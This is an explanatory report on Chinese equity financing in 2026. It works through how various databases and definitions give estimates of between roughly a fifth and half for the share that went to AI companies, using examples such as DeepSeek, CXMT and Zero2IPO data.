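# The share of Chinese equity financing that went to AI companies in 2026

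## How Chinese companies raise equity

Equity financing is money that a company raises by selling shares in itself. Chinese companies raise it privately from venture funds, state funds, other companies and wealthy individuals, and publicly on the stock exchanges of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing and Hong Kong. According to press reports in August 2026, almost half of this money was going to artificial-intelligence companies. The reports linked the rise to wider support from the Chinese government, and linked that support to an American AI model called Mythos.

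Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed ways to exploit many of them without human steering. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair their software first. Chinese officials could not get it, and by August they feared it would be used as an offensive cyber weapon, according to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They also asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. Some of the worry was commercial. ChinaTalk's *Claude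 Mythos* describes an essay for Chinese founders that was gloomy about the future of open AI labs with weaker models.

### Equity and debt

A company that borrows money owes interest and repayment on a set date, however badly it is doing. When it sells shares instead, it gives investors part ownership and usually promises them no payments. The investors lose their money if the company fails, but their shares may become worth many times what they paid if it does well.

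Young AI companies rely on equity because they spend heavily on chips and researchers and have few assets that a bank could seize. Even successful ones are poor candidates for loans. MiniMax and Zhipu, which develop large AI models, were both still losing money when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $79 million for MiniMax and 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million) for Zhipu.

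### One company, from first round to follow-on sale

An AI start-up whose founders hold 8 million shares might issue 2 million more in its first private round (a sale of new shares in an unlisted company) and sell them to a venture fund at 10 yuan each. The company would get 20 million yuan and the fund would get a fifth of its shares. At that price, all 10 million shares together would be worth 100 million yuan, which is the company's valuation. Nobody has paid that amount. News reports often give both figures, but only the money raised is equity financing. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026), for example, reported that the AI lab DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion.

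Two years later the start-up needs more computing power. It raises 500 million yuan by selling 2.5 million new shares at 200 yuan each to a larger venture fund, an internet company and a state fund. The founders' holding falls from 80% to 64% and the first fund's from 20% to 16%, but the first fund's shares are now worth 400 million yuan on paper.

What private investors receive is more than a plain share. Han Kun's *汉坤2025年度VC/PE项目数据分析报告* (2026), a law firm's analysis of roughly 250 deals it handled in 2025, shows the usual package. In 93% of the deals investors had first call on shares in later rounds, and in 89% they stood ahead of the founders if someone bought the company or it closed down. The terms can also differ within one round. Citing The Information, Gordon describes how Tencent, JD.com and the battery maker CATL accepted no votes and a five-year ban on selling their DeepSeek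 shares, while a state AI fund got votes and no such ban. (The biggest cheque, almost $3 billion, came from DeepSeek's own founder. That is equity financing too.)

Dividends are unlikely, so investors must wait for an exit to get their money back: a sale of their shares, a sale of the whole company, or a stock-exchange listing. Across all industries, PwC's mid-year review of Chinese deals, *普华永道中国企业并购市场2026年中回顾及展望* (2026), counts 838 exits by sale and 108 by listing in the first half of 2026. For AI companies, however, listings account for most of the exit value, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), which uses records from the data firm PitchBook.

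Chinese investors often have another way to exit, the right to demand that the company or its founders buy back their shares, which makes their equity a little like debt. About 80% of Han Kun's deals included this right. In 83% of those, investors could use it if the company failed to go public by a deadline. The price was usually the original investment plus interest, which averaged about 8% a year. If the imagined start-up missed a five-year deadline, the investors who paid 500 million yuan could demand about 700 million. They might not be able to collect it, since a company that cannot list may not have 700 million yuan, and the founders almost certainly don't. Statistics still count the whole investment as equity.

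In Han Kun's deals, about 40% of the listing deadlines fell three to five years after the round closed, but Tng and George put the median time to exit for Chinese AI companies at nearly ten years by 2025, up from five or six in the late 2010s. The two periods start at different times, and many early investors grant longer deadlines, but plenty of founders must still have good reason to list as soon as an exchange will accept them.

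The start-up then sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). It sells 2.5 million new shares at 800 yuan each and receives 2 billion yuan. The buyers are fund managers, insurers and individual savers, who get ordinary shares that they can resell on the exchange. The first venture fund paid 20 million yuan for its 2 million shares, which are now worth 1.6 billion yuan. It can sell them once any ban on early selling ends, but that sale is not equity financing because the company receives none of the money. A rise in the share price is not equity financing either. *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026) reported that CXMT, a memory-chip maker, raised more than $8.6 billion in its Shanghai IPO in July 2026 and that its shares rose 466% on the first day of trading. That gain went to the investors who had bought at the offer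 price.

A year later, the start-up makes a follow-on sale, meaning a sale of new shares by a company already listed. It issues 1 million shares at 1,000 yuan each, mostly to large investors, who can also sell their shares on the exchange. It has now raised 3.52 billion yuan of equity in total. A count of only private rounds would include 520 million yuan of that, or about 15%.

### The exchanges, and whether Hong Kong is China

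Mainland China has three stock exchanges. Shanghai has a main board and the STAR Market, its board for technology companies. Shenzhen has a main board and ChiNext, for younger growth companies. Beijing's exchange, the newest, serves smaller firms. All three trade in yuan, and China limits foreign purchases on them. Individual investors do much of the trading in Shanghai. Hong Kong has its own currency and market regulator, and its buyers are far more international.

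According to Gordon, "national champions", companies that lead their field or replace technology restricted by American export controls, tend to list on the mainland first. CXMT did this, as did Moore Threads, which designs graphics chips like Nvidia's. MiniMax and Zhipu chose Hong Kong. DeepSeek is aiming for the STAR Market, while Moonshot, another model developer, is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. A lack of profits doesn't necessarily rule out either place. Hong Kong admits unprofitable technology firms under a rule called Chapter 18C (Caixin, 2026). In June, the Shanghai exchange clarified a path to listing for AI firms without much revenue, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026).

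Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong IPO as an overseas listing, so it is debatable whether the money counts as "equity raised in China". A mainland company needs the securities regulator's approval before listing there. *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (王, 张 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2026) counts 85 mainland companies that listed outside the mainland in the first half of 2026, 82 of them in Hong Kong. One of the 82 listed "by introduction", which admits existing shares to trading and raises no money.

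Statisticians draw the border in different places. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026) gives each market its own chapter. Chan's $54 billion, a figure from the data company LSEG, adds Hong Kong to Shanghai and leaves out Shenzhen and Beijing. PwC's word for "domestic" takes in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and so does PitchBook's "Greater China", as defined by Gao (2024), in *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown*. The choice moves a lot of money. Hong Kong IPOs alone raised almost $14 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gordon (2026). Technology IPOs on the mainland had raised $3.1 billion by late June, in a Reuters count carried by AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026). (The first figure covers every industry and the second only technology, so they give a sense of scale rather than a ratio.)

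Second listings are also hard to classify as either IPOs or follow-on sales. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for AI data centres, already had shares trading in Shenzhen when it planned an $8 billion sale in Hong Kong in July. The sale counts as an IPO in Hong Kong, although it is a follow-on sale for the company.

### Yuan funds, dollar funds and guidance funds

Yuan venture funds raise money inside China from state bodies, companies and rich individuals, and usually buy shares directly in a mainland company. Dollar funds raise money largely abroad, from investors such as pension funds and university endowments. They have traditionally bought shares in a holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, that controls the Chinese business through ownership or contracts. About 65% of Han Kun's 2025 deals were in yuan and 34% in dollars. According to Caixin, state-backed yuan investors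 are the main source of new money for venture funds, and dollar investors have only recently started looking at China again.

Offshore holding companies complicate a listing. StepFun, a model developer, decided to drop its offshore structure before its IPO, and Moonshot was weighing the same step in April, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). Such holding companies also make Chinese equity financing harder to count, because a strict definition of "Chinese company" would exclude a Beijing lab owned by a Cayman firm.

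Government guidance funds are state-financed funds that invest in industries the state favours, either directly or through other funds. In *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, Yap (2026) writes that these funds tend to prefer companies past the earliest stage. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing company and is arguing for other sources of capital. State money more broadly, including money from state-owned companies, is now common. Investors with state or government ties took part in nearly 40% of Han Kun's deals, and in more than half of those where the start-up was a mainland company.

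Guidance funds put money into venture funds, which then invest in companies. Chinese reports often call both steps fundraising, but companies receive money only in the second. Yap's figure of 154 billion yuan for newly registered venture funds in the first five months of 2026 covers money intended for companies, so adding it to what companies raised would count some of the same money twice.

### Who counts the money

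Six data providers come up often. Zero2IPO, a Beijing research and investment group, tracks the fundraising, investments and exits of Chinese venture and private-equity funds. IT Juzi, also in Beijing, keeps a database of start-ups and their private rounds. PitchBook, an American firm owned by Morningstar, records venture deals worldwide and lists IPOs separately, as exits. DealStreetAsia, a news service in Singapore, compiles start-up rounds across Asia. Dealogic and LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) serve investment banks and mainly cover the deals those banks handle, including IPOs, follow-on sales and mergers.

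Totals for the same quarter can differ widely. For April to June 2026, DealStreetAsia's *Greater China Deal Review* (2026) puts start-up funding at $26.7 billion. KPMG puts venture investment at $35.1 billion, almost a third more, even though its figure covers a smaller territory than Greater China. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a start-up. KPMG's list of large rounds includes $3 billion for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is, according to Caixin, China's most valuable private company.

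Totals also differ because many private companies announce a round without saying how much they raised. PwC counts such deals but adds nothing to the total for them. Its venture category, which combines rounds under $10 million with rounds of unknown size, shows 4,466 deals worth $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The average is about $400,000 per deal, which is low more because of missing amounts than because of small rounds. A data provider can instead estimate the missing amounts, as PitchBook began doing in its American reports in 2025 for company sales, most of which have no disclosed price (PitchBook-NVCA, 2025). For the same deals, a total that includes estimates will be larger than one that doesn't.

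PwC warns that LSEG and ChinaVenture, a Chinese database, record deals when the parties announce them, and that some of these deals never close. Investors may also pay in instalments, or a round may grow while it is still open. PitchBook lists a $700 million DeepSeek round as closed in August 2025, but Gordon calls the company's June 2026 round its first from outside investors. Caixin also described DeepSeek in May 2026 as long known for avoiding outside money, so the 2025 entry looks doubtful.

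Public listings are better documented, but their figures can also be misread. PitchBook's "exit value" for Chinese AI companies in 2026 had reached $25.9 billion by 12 April. The four best-known listings included in that figure, all in Hong Kong in January, raised $2.4 billion. The four companies' combined valuations come to about $24 billion, so exit value evidently measures what companies were worth, and only the $2.4 billion is equity financing. Tng and George also put STAR Market exits by AI companies at "effectively zero". That is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 Shanghai listing of Moore Threads, which is among their own top AI deals. Moore Threads and another chip designer, MetaX, together raised 11.5 billion yuan in their IPOs, according to Caixin's February count.

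## What "almost half" measures

The AI share is a fraction:

AI share = equity raised by AI companies ÷ equity raised by all companies

The AI total and the overall total have to cover the same period, place and kinds of fundraising. Money raised by AI companies counts in both totals and increases the share, while money raised by other companies, such as drug firms and banks, counts only in the overall total and reduces it.

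"All companies" doesn't specify which sales of shares to count. A venture investor would probably count only private rounds, and a stockbroker might count only IPOs. Someone interested in the whole economy would count every sale of new shares, including follow-on sales by companies that listed decades ago. Counting only private rounds gives AI companies about half of the total for the first quarter of 2026. The figures for the stock exchanges are less complete, but they mostly suggest a lower proportion.

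### Private investment in the first quarter

Zero2IPO counted 2,568 investments in China between January and March 2026, with disclosed amounts that add up to 234.4 billion yuan. Nearly 600 of those investments went to AI companies, which raised more than 110 billion yuan. Both totals appear in a Shanghai Securities News report by 窦 (2026), *一季度AI领域总投资金额超1100亿元 产业链投资机会加速涌现*, and in a brief from OODA Loop, which converts the AI amount to $16.2 billion. The division is short:

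110 ÷ 234.4 = 0.469, or about 47%

Since AI companies raised "more than" 110 billion yuan, 47% is a minimum. They would have needed about 117 billion to reach exactly half.

The same quarter looks different by number of deals. AI companies account for about 23% of the investments, so the average AI deal, at roughly 180 million yuan, was almost three times the size of the average deal elsewhere. (Both averages are a little rough, because some of the deals have no disclosed amount.)

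Those missing amounts also affect the AI share, in a direction that is hard to guess. AI start-ups in a boom have good reason to announce how much they raised, while a maker of industrial valves may have less. If the undisclosed deals added a tenth to what non-AI companies raised and nothing to what AI companies raised, the AI share would fall from 47% to 45%. If AI companies instead left a larger fraction of their funding undisclosed than other companies did, the share would be above 47%.

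Zero2IPO's total is wider than venture capital because it includes private-equity funds, which tend to buy into larger and older companies. Tng and George measure AI's share of venture investment alone and find that it is growing. The same amount of AI investment can easily be a higher share of this narrower total. If 30 billion yuan of Zero2IPO's total had gone into private-equity deals, none involving AI companies, leaving those deals out would raise AI's share from 47% to 54%.

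A much higher figure also comes from Zero2IPO, whose chairman, Ni Zhengdong, told a conference in June that 90% of the year's private-market money had gone to "AI + technology" (王, 2026, *“AI+科技”带动一级市场回暖 创投机构迎退出收获期*). Ni said investors were concentrating on robots, quantum technology, nuclear fusion, chips and commercial spaceflight as well as AI. The category is wide enough that 90% is compatible with 47% for AI.

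### Some of the private money may be IPO money

Zero2IPO's figures may not cover only private financing. 窦 mentions that the chip designers Biren and Axera and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax all went public during the quarter, and that their cornerstone rounds raised a lot of money. Cornerstone investors are institutions that agree, before an IPO opens, to buy a fixed amount of the stock at the offer price. They are often the same funds that invest in private rounds, so a database of fund investments could reasonably include these purchases, even though the company sells the shares in its IPO.

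OODA Loop's brief also suggests that at least some of the first-quarter AI total was IPO money. It names MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) among the labs that led the total, and both companies listed in January.

Cornerstone money has a modest effect on the share. Four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in January together raised $2.4 billion, about 16 billion yuan at OODA Loop's exchange rate. If all of that money were in both of Zero2IPO's totals, removing it would leave 94 billion yuan out of 218 billion, or 43%. Cornerstone investors usually buy only part of an IPO, so the correction for these four companies should be smaller. The cornerstone money matters more to anyone adding IPOs to the private total, because they would count it twice.

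The figures may also include sales of existing shares, which bring the company no money. In Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026), Alan Song of the venture firm SoftBank China Capital says that once a company's valuation has risen far enough, the firm needs to sell at least some of its old shares to return money to its own investors. A database may record the purchase as an investment, and rising valuations make such sales more tempting in AI than in most industries.

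### IPOs alone

LSEG's total of $54 billion, which Fortune (2026) published at the end of August, covers IPOs and secondary listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai since the start of the year. It includes every industry, so it belongs in the denominator when calculating AI companies' share.

CXMT, the memory-chip maker, raised at least $8.6 billion. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts, planned to raise $8 billion in Hong Kong, and the four January listings raised $2.4 billion. If Innolight raised what it planned, these add up to $19 billion, or 35% of LSEG's total. That is a minimum for a count that includes AI suppliers, because it leaves out all the smaller AI listings. The four January listings alone make up only 4%, so the result depends even more on which companies count as AI companies here than it does for private rounds.

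Even the size of CXMT's IPO is uncertain. Thairath Online's *China Accelerates Closing the Gap to Enable Tech Firms Faster Access* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg article, puts it at about $9.8 billion rather than $8.6 billion. Underwriters may have sold extra shares to meet strong demand, since the difference is close to 15%, the most they can usually add to a Shanghai IPO this way. Using the higher amount in the numerator raises the floor from 35% to 37%.

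The number of listings is a poor guide to the amount raised. According to JBizNews' *Hong Kong Cements Its Role as China’s AI Capital Market*, 23 of the 27 Chinese AI-related companies that had gone public in 2026 chose Hong Kong. CXMT then raised more than three times as much in Shanghai as the four January companies had raised in Hong Kong. The article's full headline also mentions $14 billion in one quarter, which roughly matches Gordon's figure for Hong Kong IPOs across all industries in the first quarter, though a reader could easily mistake it for AI money.

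### Private rounds and IPOs together

The AI share of private rounds and IPOs combined is an average of the two separate shares, weighted by the money raised in each. Adding IPOs to private rounds therefore raises the AI share only if AI companies took a larger share of the IPO money than of the private money.

For the first quarter, Hong Kong's IPOs come to almost $14 billion, or about 95 billion yuan. Together with Zero2IPO's 234.4 billion, that makes roughly 330 billion yuan. On the AI side, 110 billion plus 16 billion from the four January listings makes 126 billion:

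126 ÷ 330 = 0.38, or about 38%

Other AI companies also listed in Hong Kong during the quarter, and counting the money they raised would increase the combined share. For that share to return to 47%, AI companies would have had to raise about 45 billion yuan in Hong Kong, nearly three times what the four raised. The double-counted cornerstone money also adds some error, but too little to make up the difference.

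The sum also omits the mainland exchanges. They probably would not have added much AI money that early in the year, because mainland technology IPOs had raised only $3.1 billion by late June, according to a Reuters count published by AsiaOne. Including mainland IPOs in other industries would lower the AI share.

### Follow-on sales

Follow-on sales can change the result more than IPOs do, because large listed companies can raise a great deal at once. After reporting its results for April to June 2026, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, sold about $10.2 billion of shares to selected investors to pay for more AI development, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That sale is worth more than 60% of what Zero2IPO counted for all AI companies in the first quarter.

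Adding Alibaba's placement to the $54 billion in the IPO calculation brings the total to $64 billion. Counting Alibaba as an AI company raises the known AI part to $29 billion, and the share goes from 35% to 45%. The share falls to 30% if Alibaba counts as a shopping company, even though it would still be spending the money on AI.

In official Chinese usage, "equity financing" can mean money raised on the exchanges, excluding private rounds. China Daily's *China's capital market poised for major expansion in next five years* (2026) uses the term this way, reporting 5.9 trillion yuan of equity financing on the major Chinese exchanges from 2021 to 2025. That is an average of about 295 billion yuan a quarter, more than Zero2IPO's total for the first quarter of 2026.

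If companies sold shares on the exchanges at that average pace in early 2026, adding the resulting 295 billion yuan to Zero2IPO's total would give about 529 billion for all companies. The AI share would be 21% if AI companies raised none of the exchange money, and 32% if they raised a fifth of it. They would need slightly more than half of the exchange money to bring the overall share up to 50%. Past averages are a poor guide to any single quarter, but many banks, manufacturers and utilities also sell shares, so AI companies would raise half of all equity financing only in an extraordinary quarter.

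### Bonds and loans

The fraction excludes debt, although debt often appears in the same news stories. According to a Bloomberg article retold by Thairath Online, Chinese technology companies raised about $217 billion over two years through IPOs and bonds. That figure can't be used to calculate AI's share of equity financing because it covers all of technology, mixes borrowing with equity, and leaves out private rounds. Bonds make up a large part of the total, with at least $38 billion issued in 2026 by August.

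AI companies seem to use bonds less than that total might suggest. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), which surveyed 13 listed firms including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and several data-centre operators, concludes that China's AI firms rely heavily on equity and bank loans and have not yet turned to bonds. The AI share doesn't include those loans, so a data-centre operator could double its bank loans without changing it. In one count, AI companies received 47% of the equity, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their money came from equity.

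### A quarter, a half-year and a year to date

Zero2IPO's 47% covers only January to March. Applying it to the whole year would be risky because a single large round can move a quarterly share by several points. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round (about 50 billion yuan) was still news on 29 June, when Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, described it as a record. If it had closed in March, the first-quarter share would have been 56%, not 47%.

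Companies have also been raising rounds in quick succession. 窦 notes that Moonshot and the robotics company Galaxea each completed several rounds in the first quarter. 王 reports that Niu Kuiguang of the investment firm IDG Capital told the June conference about a project that had completed three rounds within a short time. In a calmer year, some of that money would have arrived several quarters later, so a high share in one quarter may partly reflect funding that would otherwise have counted toward the next few.

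IT Juzi counted more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in financing for AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global, more than it counted in all of 2025. Yicai Global doesn't give the matching total for all companies, which is needed to calculate AI's share.

An AI share calculated from Zero2IPO, KPMG and IT Juzi figures would mix three definitions of a deal. Zero2IPO's total for the first quarter plus KPMG's $35.1 billion of venture investment for the second is about 470 billion yuan, and IT Juzi's 300 billion yuan for AI companies is 64% of that. KPMG's figure leaves out private-equity deals that Zero2IPO would include, and IT Juzi may count some companies as AI companies that Zero2IPO does not.

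For the private AI share for the half-year to be 50% or less, all companies together would need to have raised at least 600 billion yuan. That means at least 366 billion in the second quarter, 56% more than in the first. This is possible, since Zero2IPO expected second-quarter investment to jump, according to 王, and DeepSeek's round would account for a good part of the increase. Still, if IT Juzi and Zero2IPO count in roughly the same way, the share was more likely above half than below it.

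Year-to-date totals grow every week, so two of them are comparable only if they end on the same day. A few days can make a large difference to the IPO figures. According to Gordon, CXMT began trading in Shanghai on 27 July and Innolight in Hong Kong on 30 July, so LSEG's late-August total includes both listings and any first-half total excludes them. Without them, the $54 billion falls to about $37 billion, and the known AI share falls from 35% to the 6% raised by the four January listings.

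More large listings could move the figure again. Thairath Online reported on 11 August that Moonshot had told investors it aimed to go public within about six months, so the money from its IPO could count toward the total for either 2026 or 2027.

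## Which companies count as AI companies

A narrow count includes only developers of AI models and AI software, such as DeepSeek or a start-up that sells a video generator. A broad count adds companies that supply these developers or build AI into machines, such as chip designers, robot makers and data-centre operators. The narrow count is more useful for comparing the budgets of Chinese and American labs, and the broad one for estimating how much money is at risk if the AI boom ends.

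IT Juzi, the start-up database, uses a broad count but publishes enough detail to work out a narrower one. Writing for IT Juzi, 吴 (2026), in *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元*, reports that AI companies raised 307.7 billion yuan in private rounds in the first half of 2026, or 48.6% of the market. All companies together must therefore have raised about 633 billion. (That puts the half-year share just below 50%, although the rough comparison with Zero2IPO's first quarter had pointed to slightly more than half.) Large-model companies raised 159.9 billion yuan:

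159.9 ÷ 633 = 0.25, or about 25%

This is a low estimate for a narrow count, because it omits AI software companies that have no large model of their own. Subtracting robots (90.6 billion yuan) from the broad total gives a high estimate of 217 billion yuan, or 34%, which still includes chips. AI companies' share is therefore roughly a quarter to a third under the narrow count, compared with almost half under the broad one.

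IT Juzi counts any deal it tags "artificial intelligence", whatever the company's industry, and the same deal can appear in several categories. According to 吴, two categories totaling 106.8 billion yuan make up 18% of the sum of all categories. This implies a sum of about 593 billion yuan, nearly twice what AI companies raised. Other databases sort companies differently. 吴's report classes AI² Robotics as a humanoid-robot maker, while *半年融资2270亿* (覃, 2026) lists it among the five biggest fundraisers in large models.

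### CXMT

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory that holds the data a computer is processing. The argument for calling it an AI company is that AI drives demand for its chips. Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026) ties CXMT's rise to the generative AI boom, which has pushed demand for memory chips to unprecedented levels. Chan reports that CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan, more than eight times its revenue a year earlier, and attributes the jump to demand for chips needed for AI.

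The argument against counting CXMT as an AI company is based on its product. Gordon describes CXMT's memory as a part for PCs, smartphones and other electronic devices, and Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) likewise places its growth particularly in consumer electronics. The most advanced AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips next to the processor. CXMT earmarked none of its IPO money for high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO*. The money is for upgrading production lines, improving its DRAM technology and researching future DRAM.

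Both arguments can be right. If larger memory makers switch factories to high-bandwidth memory, they make less ordinary memory and its price rises. CXMT could then earn far more because of AI without selling chips to AI data centres.

Its investors may not have been thinking mainly about AI either. Nearly 10 million investor accounts applied for shares, and *Chinese memory giant CXMT oversubscribed 212 times in mega Shanghai IPO* (Liu, 2026) describes the company as a rare listed proxy for Beijing's drive to make its own semiconductors. CXMT clearly fails the narrow test. It passes the broad one on a generous reading, in which supplying AI includes making a general-purpose part that AI has made scarce. Because the listing was so large, any estimate of AI's share of IPO financing should come with a second figure that treats CXMT as an ordinary chipmaker.

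### Moore Threads, Unitree, Innolight and CATL

Moore Threads designs graphics processors, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models, and also sells them for graphics and scientific computing. Tng and George include it in PitchBook's AI data. Because its main business is chips rather than models or software, it belongs only in the broad count. It closed a $720 million private round in February 2025 and went public that December, so unless it has sold more shares since, it adds nothing to the 2026 total under either definition.

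Unitree makes humanoid robots and listed in Shanghai in August 2026. Chan reports its first-day share gain but not how much it raised. Those who count robot makers as AI companies point out that a robot needs AI models to perceive its surroundings and decide what to do, and that progress in these models is a large part of why investors want robots now. But Unitree sells machines, and 覃 attributes its early profitability to making its own core components on a large scale, which is a manufacturer's advantage. Liu Yinghang of the advisory firm Scale Partners warns in Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* that robots will have only short-term commercial value if their use stays limited to demonstrations, marketing and research. ("Embodied AI" means AI that controls a physical body.) The broad count includes Unitree and most of the ten robotics-related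 companies that Yicai says listed in Hong Kong in the first half.

Zhongji Innolight makes optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel through fibre between the machines in a data centre. It planned to raise $8 billion in Hong Kong in July. It has a stronger case for inclusion than CXMT because Gordon describes its product specifically as equipment for AI data centres. However, transceivers also carry data unrelated to AI, such as films, and data centres also need cooling, transformers and concrete. A broad count could sensibly include companies that sell specialised computing equipment and exclude those that would sell much the same product for any large building.

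CATL, the battery maker, does not count as an AI company. Data centres buy batteries for storage and backup power, but so do power grids, and most of CATL's batteries go into cars. Its link to AI in 2026 is that it bought shares in DeepSeek, and Gordon mentions it only as an investor in that round. Buying shares in an AI company doesn't make the buyer an AI company, or Tencent and JD.com would qualify for the same reason. The money CATL invested is already in the AI total as part of DeepSeek's round. If CATL counted as an AI company and sold new shares to pay for such a stake, the same money would be counted twice.

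### How much CXMT raised

Reports of CXMT's listing give at least four amounts in dollars. The lowest, $4.3 billion, is the 29.5 billion yuan that the company planned to raise, according to Yicai. It then priced the shares to raise almost twice as much. Deloitte China, which worked on the listing, counts 6.688 billion shares, which come to 57.9 billion yuan at 8.66 yuan each. Tom's Hardware converts this to $8.6 billion. China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) converts it to $8.1 billion, evidently at an older exchange rate.

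The $9.8 billion figure includes the extra 15% of shares that the underwriters sold under an over-allotment option, or greenshoe. If the price falls below the offer price after the listing, the underwriters can cover these by buying shares on the market, which supports the price but raises no extra money for the company. If the price stays above the offer price, the company issues new shares at the offer price and keeps the proceeds.

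CXMT's shares stayed above 8.66 yuan throughout the option period, so the company issued another 1.003 billion shares. This brought the total to 66.6 billion yuan before fees, according to IT之家's *长鑫科技超额配售选择权全额行使，新增发行10.03亿股* (2026). That is $9.8 billion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is what CXMT finally raised. It makes the listing the STAR Market's largest IPO, according to 凤凰网's *长鑫科技：首次公开发行超额配售选择权全额行使* (2026).

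### The IPO share with and without CXMT

About 70 companies went public on the mainland in the first half of 2026 and raised 69.3 billion yuan, according to Deloitte's *1H 2026 review and outlook of the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong*. CXMT alone raised 66.6 billion yuan a few weeks later, which is 49% of the combined 135.9 billion. Including other July listings would lower that share a little. Whether CXMT counts as an AI company therefore determines how almost half of the mainland IPO money is classified.

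Hong Kong's large listings dilute the effect. For Hong Kong and Shanghai together, the known AI part was $19 billion of LSEG's $54 billion, or 35%, including $8.6 billion for CXMT. If CXMT counts as an ordinary chipmaker, its money stays in the overall total but leaves the AI part:

10.4 ÷ 54 = 0.19, or about 19%

Taking CXMT out of both totals, as if it had never listed, gives 23%. Using $9.8 billion for CXMT barely affects either result.

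A narrow count gives a much lower share still. Of the four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in January, only Zhipu and MiniMax develop models. Zhipu raised $559 million and MiniMax raised $619 million, together about 2% of the $54 billion. Smaller software listings would increase this share, but they could hardly bring it near 35%.

Some sources use much wider categories. Deloitte reports that nearly four-fifths of the money raised in Hong Kong IPOs in the first half went to "new economy" companies. This group includes semiconductors, AI suppliers and robotics, but also biotech and other technology firms, so the figure doesn't measure AI's share.

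### Three totals for the same half-year

IT Juzi's total of 307.7 billion yuan covers 1,203 deals. The technology news site Zhidongxi lists only 77 rounds for the same six months, worth about 126.2 billion yuan. 杨 (2026) describes this list as incomplete in *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？*. The list covers rounds of at least 100 million yuan, or about $15 million, so many of them are far too small to be megadeals, which start at $100 million.

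杨 explains that IT Juzi's total is higher because it includes smaller rounds and a wider range of companies, including robot and chip makers. The wider range seems to matter more. The 20 later-stage companies that raised the most in IT Juzi's data raised 156.5 billion yuan, more than Zhidongxi's whole list, and seven of them make humanoid robots. If Zhidongxi left out every robot company, that would account for half of the gap between the two totals. The two sources nearly agree on the three largest fundraisers, DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, which together raised 93 billion yuan in IT Juzi's data and about 90 billion in Zhidongxi's.

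The announcement date also affects which rounds are counted. The model developer ModelBest says it raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half, but Zhidongxi left out ModelBest's latest round because the company announced it on 15 July.

覃's half-year total, from a database run by the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, is harder to explain. It has more deals than IT Juzi (1,595) but less money (about 227 billion yuan), even though the database counts more kinds of fundraising. Its largest deals in the year to June 2026 include the IPO of the chip designer MetaX and a share sale by Demingli, which was already listed. IT Juzi says it excludes both kinds, though 吴's figure for Suzhou includes money that cornerstone investors paid in the IPO of Momenta, a self-driving company.

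覃's total is no higher than IT Juzi's, even though 覃 has more deals and looser rules. One likely reason is that the databases put different amounts on the same deals. 覃 has 59.7 billion yuan for robots over a full year, while IT Juzi has 90.6 billion for just the second half of that year, from about half as many deals. Sorting companies differently could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Many start-ups announce only that they raised "several hundred million yuan", so whoever compiles the data has to estimate the amount.

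### Why PitchBook's figures are so much lower

PitchBook reports that Chinese AI companies raised $10.5 billion in all of 2025 and $9.1 billion in 2026 up to 12 April. It counts a broad range of companies as AI companies, so a narrow definition does not explain these totals. Tng and George give no formal definition in their note, but their lists of AI companies include the electric-car makers NIO and Avatr, the video app Kuaishou and a recruitment platform. Of the $9.1 billion, software companies raised $3 billion, computer-hardware companies $1.9 billion and chip companies $0.1 billion. Companies in other industries raised the remaining $4.1 billion, almost half of the total.

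Most of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026) converts IT Juzi's 300 billion yuan to $44.7 billion, but this total covers six months and includes DeepSeek's June round. According to 吴, AI companies raised more than 40 billion yuan in each of April and May and more than 100 billion in June. That leaves at most 128 billion yuan, or $19 billion, for January to March.

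PitchBook's $9.1 billion is still about half of Zero2IPO's figure. PitchBook covers only venture deals and counted 286 of them, while Zero2IPO, which also includes private equity, counted nearly 600 AI investments in the first quarter. The average deal size is similar, at $32 million for PitchBook and $27 million for Zero2IPO, so the difference comes mainly from how many deals each provider includes. PitchBook, an American database, may miss some small yuan rounds.

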